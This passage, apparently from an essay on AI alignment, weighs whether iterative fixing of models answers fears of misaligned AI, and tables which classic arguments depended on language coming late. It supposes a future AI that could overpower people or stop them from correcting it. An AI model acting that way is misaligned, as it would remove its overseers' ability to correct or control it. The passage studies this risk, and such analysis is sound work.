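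Barnett and colleagues expect developers to correct such faults step by step. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released models, noticed their problems and fixed them in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they would expect this before the gap, while people can still correct a model, and that it is little evidence about a system that could stop people from correcting it.

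### Which arguments relied on the layered view

| Argument, forecast or plan | Did it rely on concepts coming before language, or on language coming late? |
|---|---|
| An intelligent system can have goals that conflict with ours | No |
| Intelligence helps with almost any goal, while friendliness helps with few | No |
| Once an AI could overpower people, its goals would have to be right the first time | No |
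| Training can produce goals that nobody intended | No |
| Human values are too complex for programmers to write out | No, but this matters less if a model can learn them from text |
| People would be foreign to a young AI | Yes |
| A machine would understand our instructions too late for us to use them in setting its goals | Yes |
| Programmers should build the senses and teach the concepts before the AI learns to talk | Yes |

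The arguments at the top of the table apply equally to an AI that learned from billiard balls and one that learned from books, but none of them shows that disaster is likely. That depends on how much control people have over an AI's goals while it is still weak, which is why the forecast about language mattered. People who expected to face a superintelligence with no way to explain what they wanted, no readable reasoning and no help from earlier systems should be somewhat less worried now. There is much less reason for people to change their minds if they mainly feared that training would instil the wrong goals.
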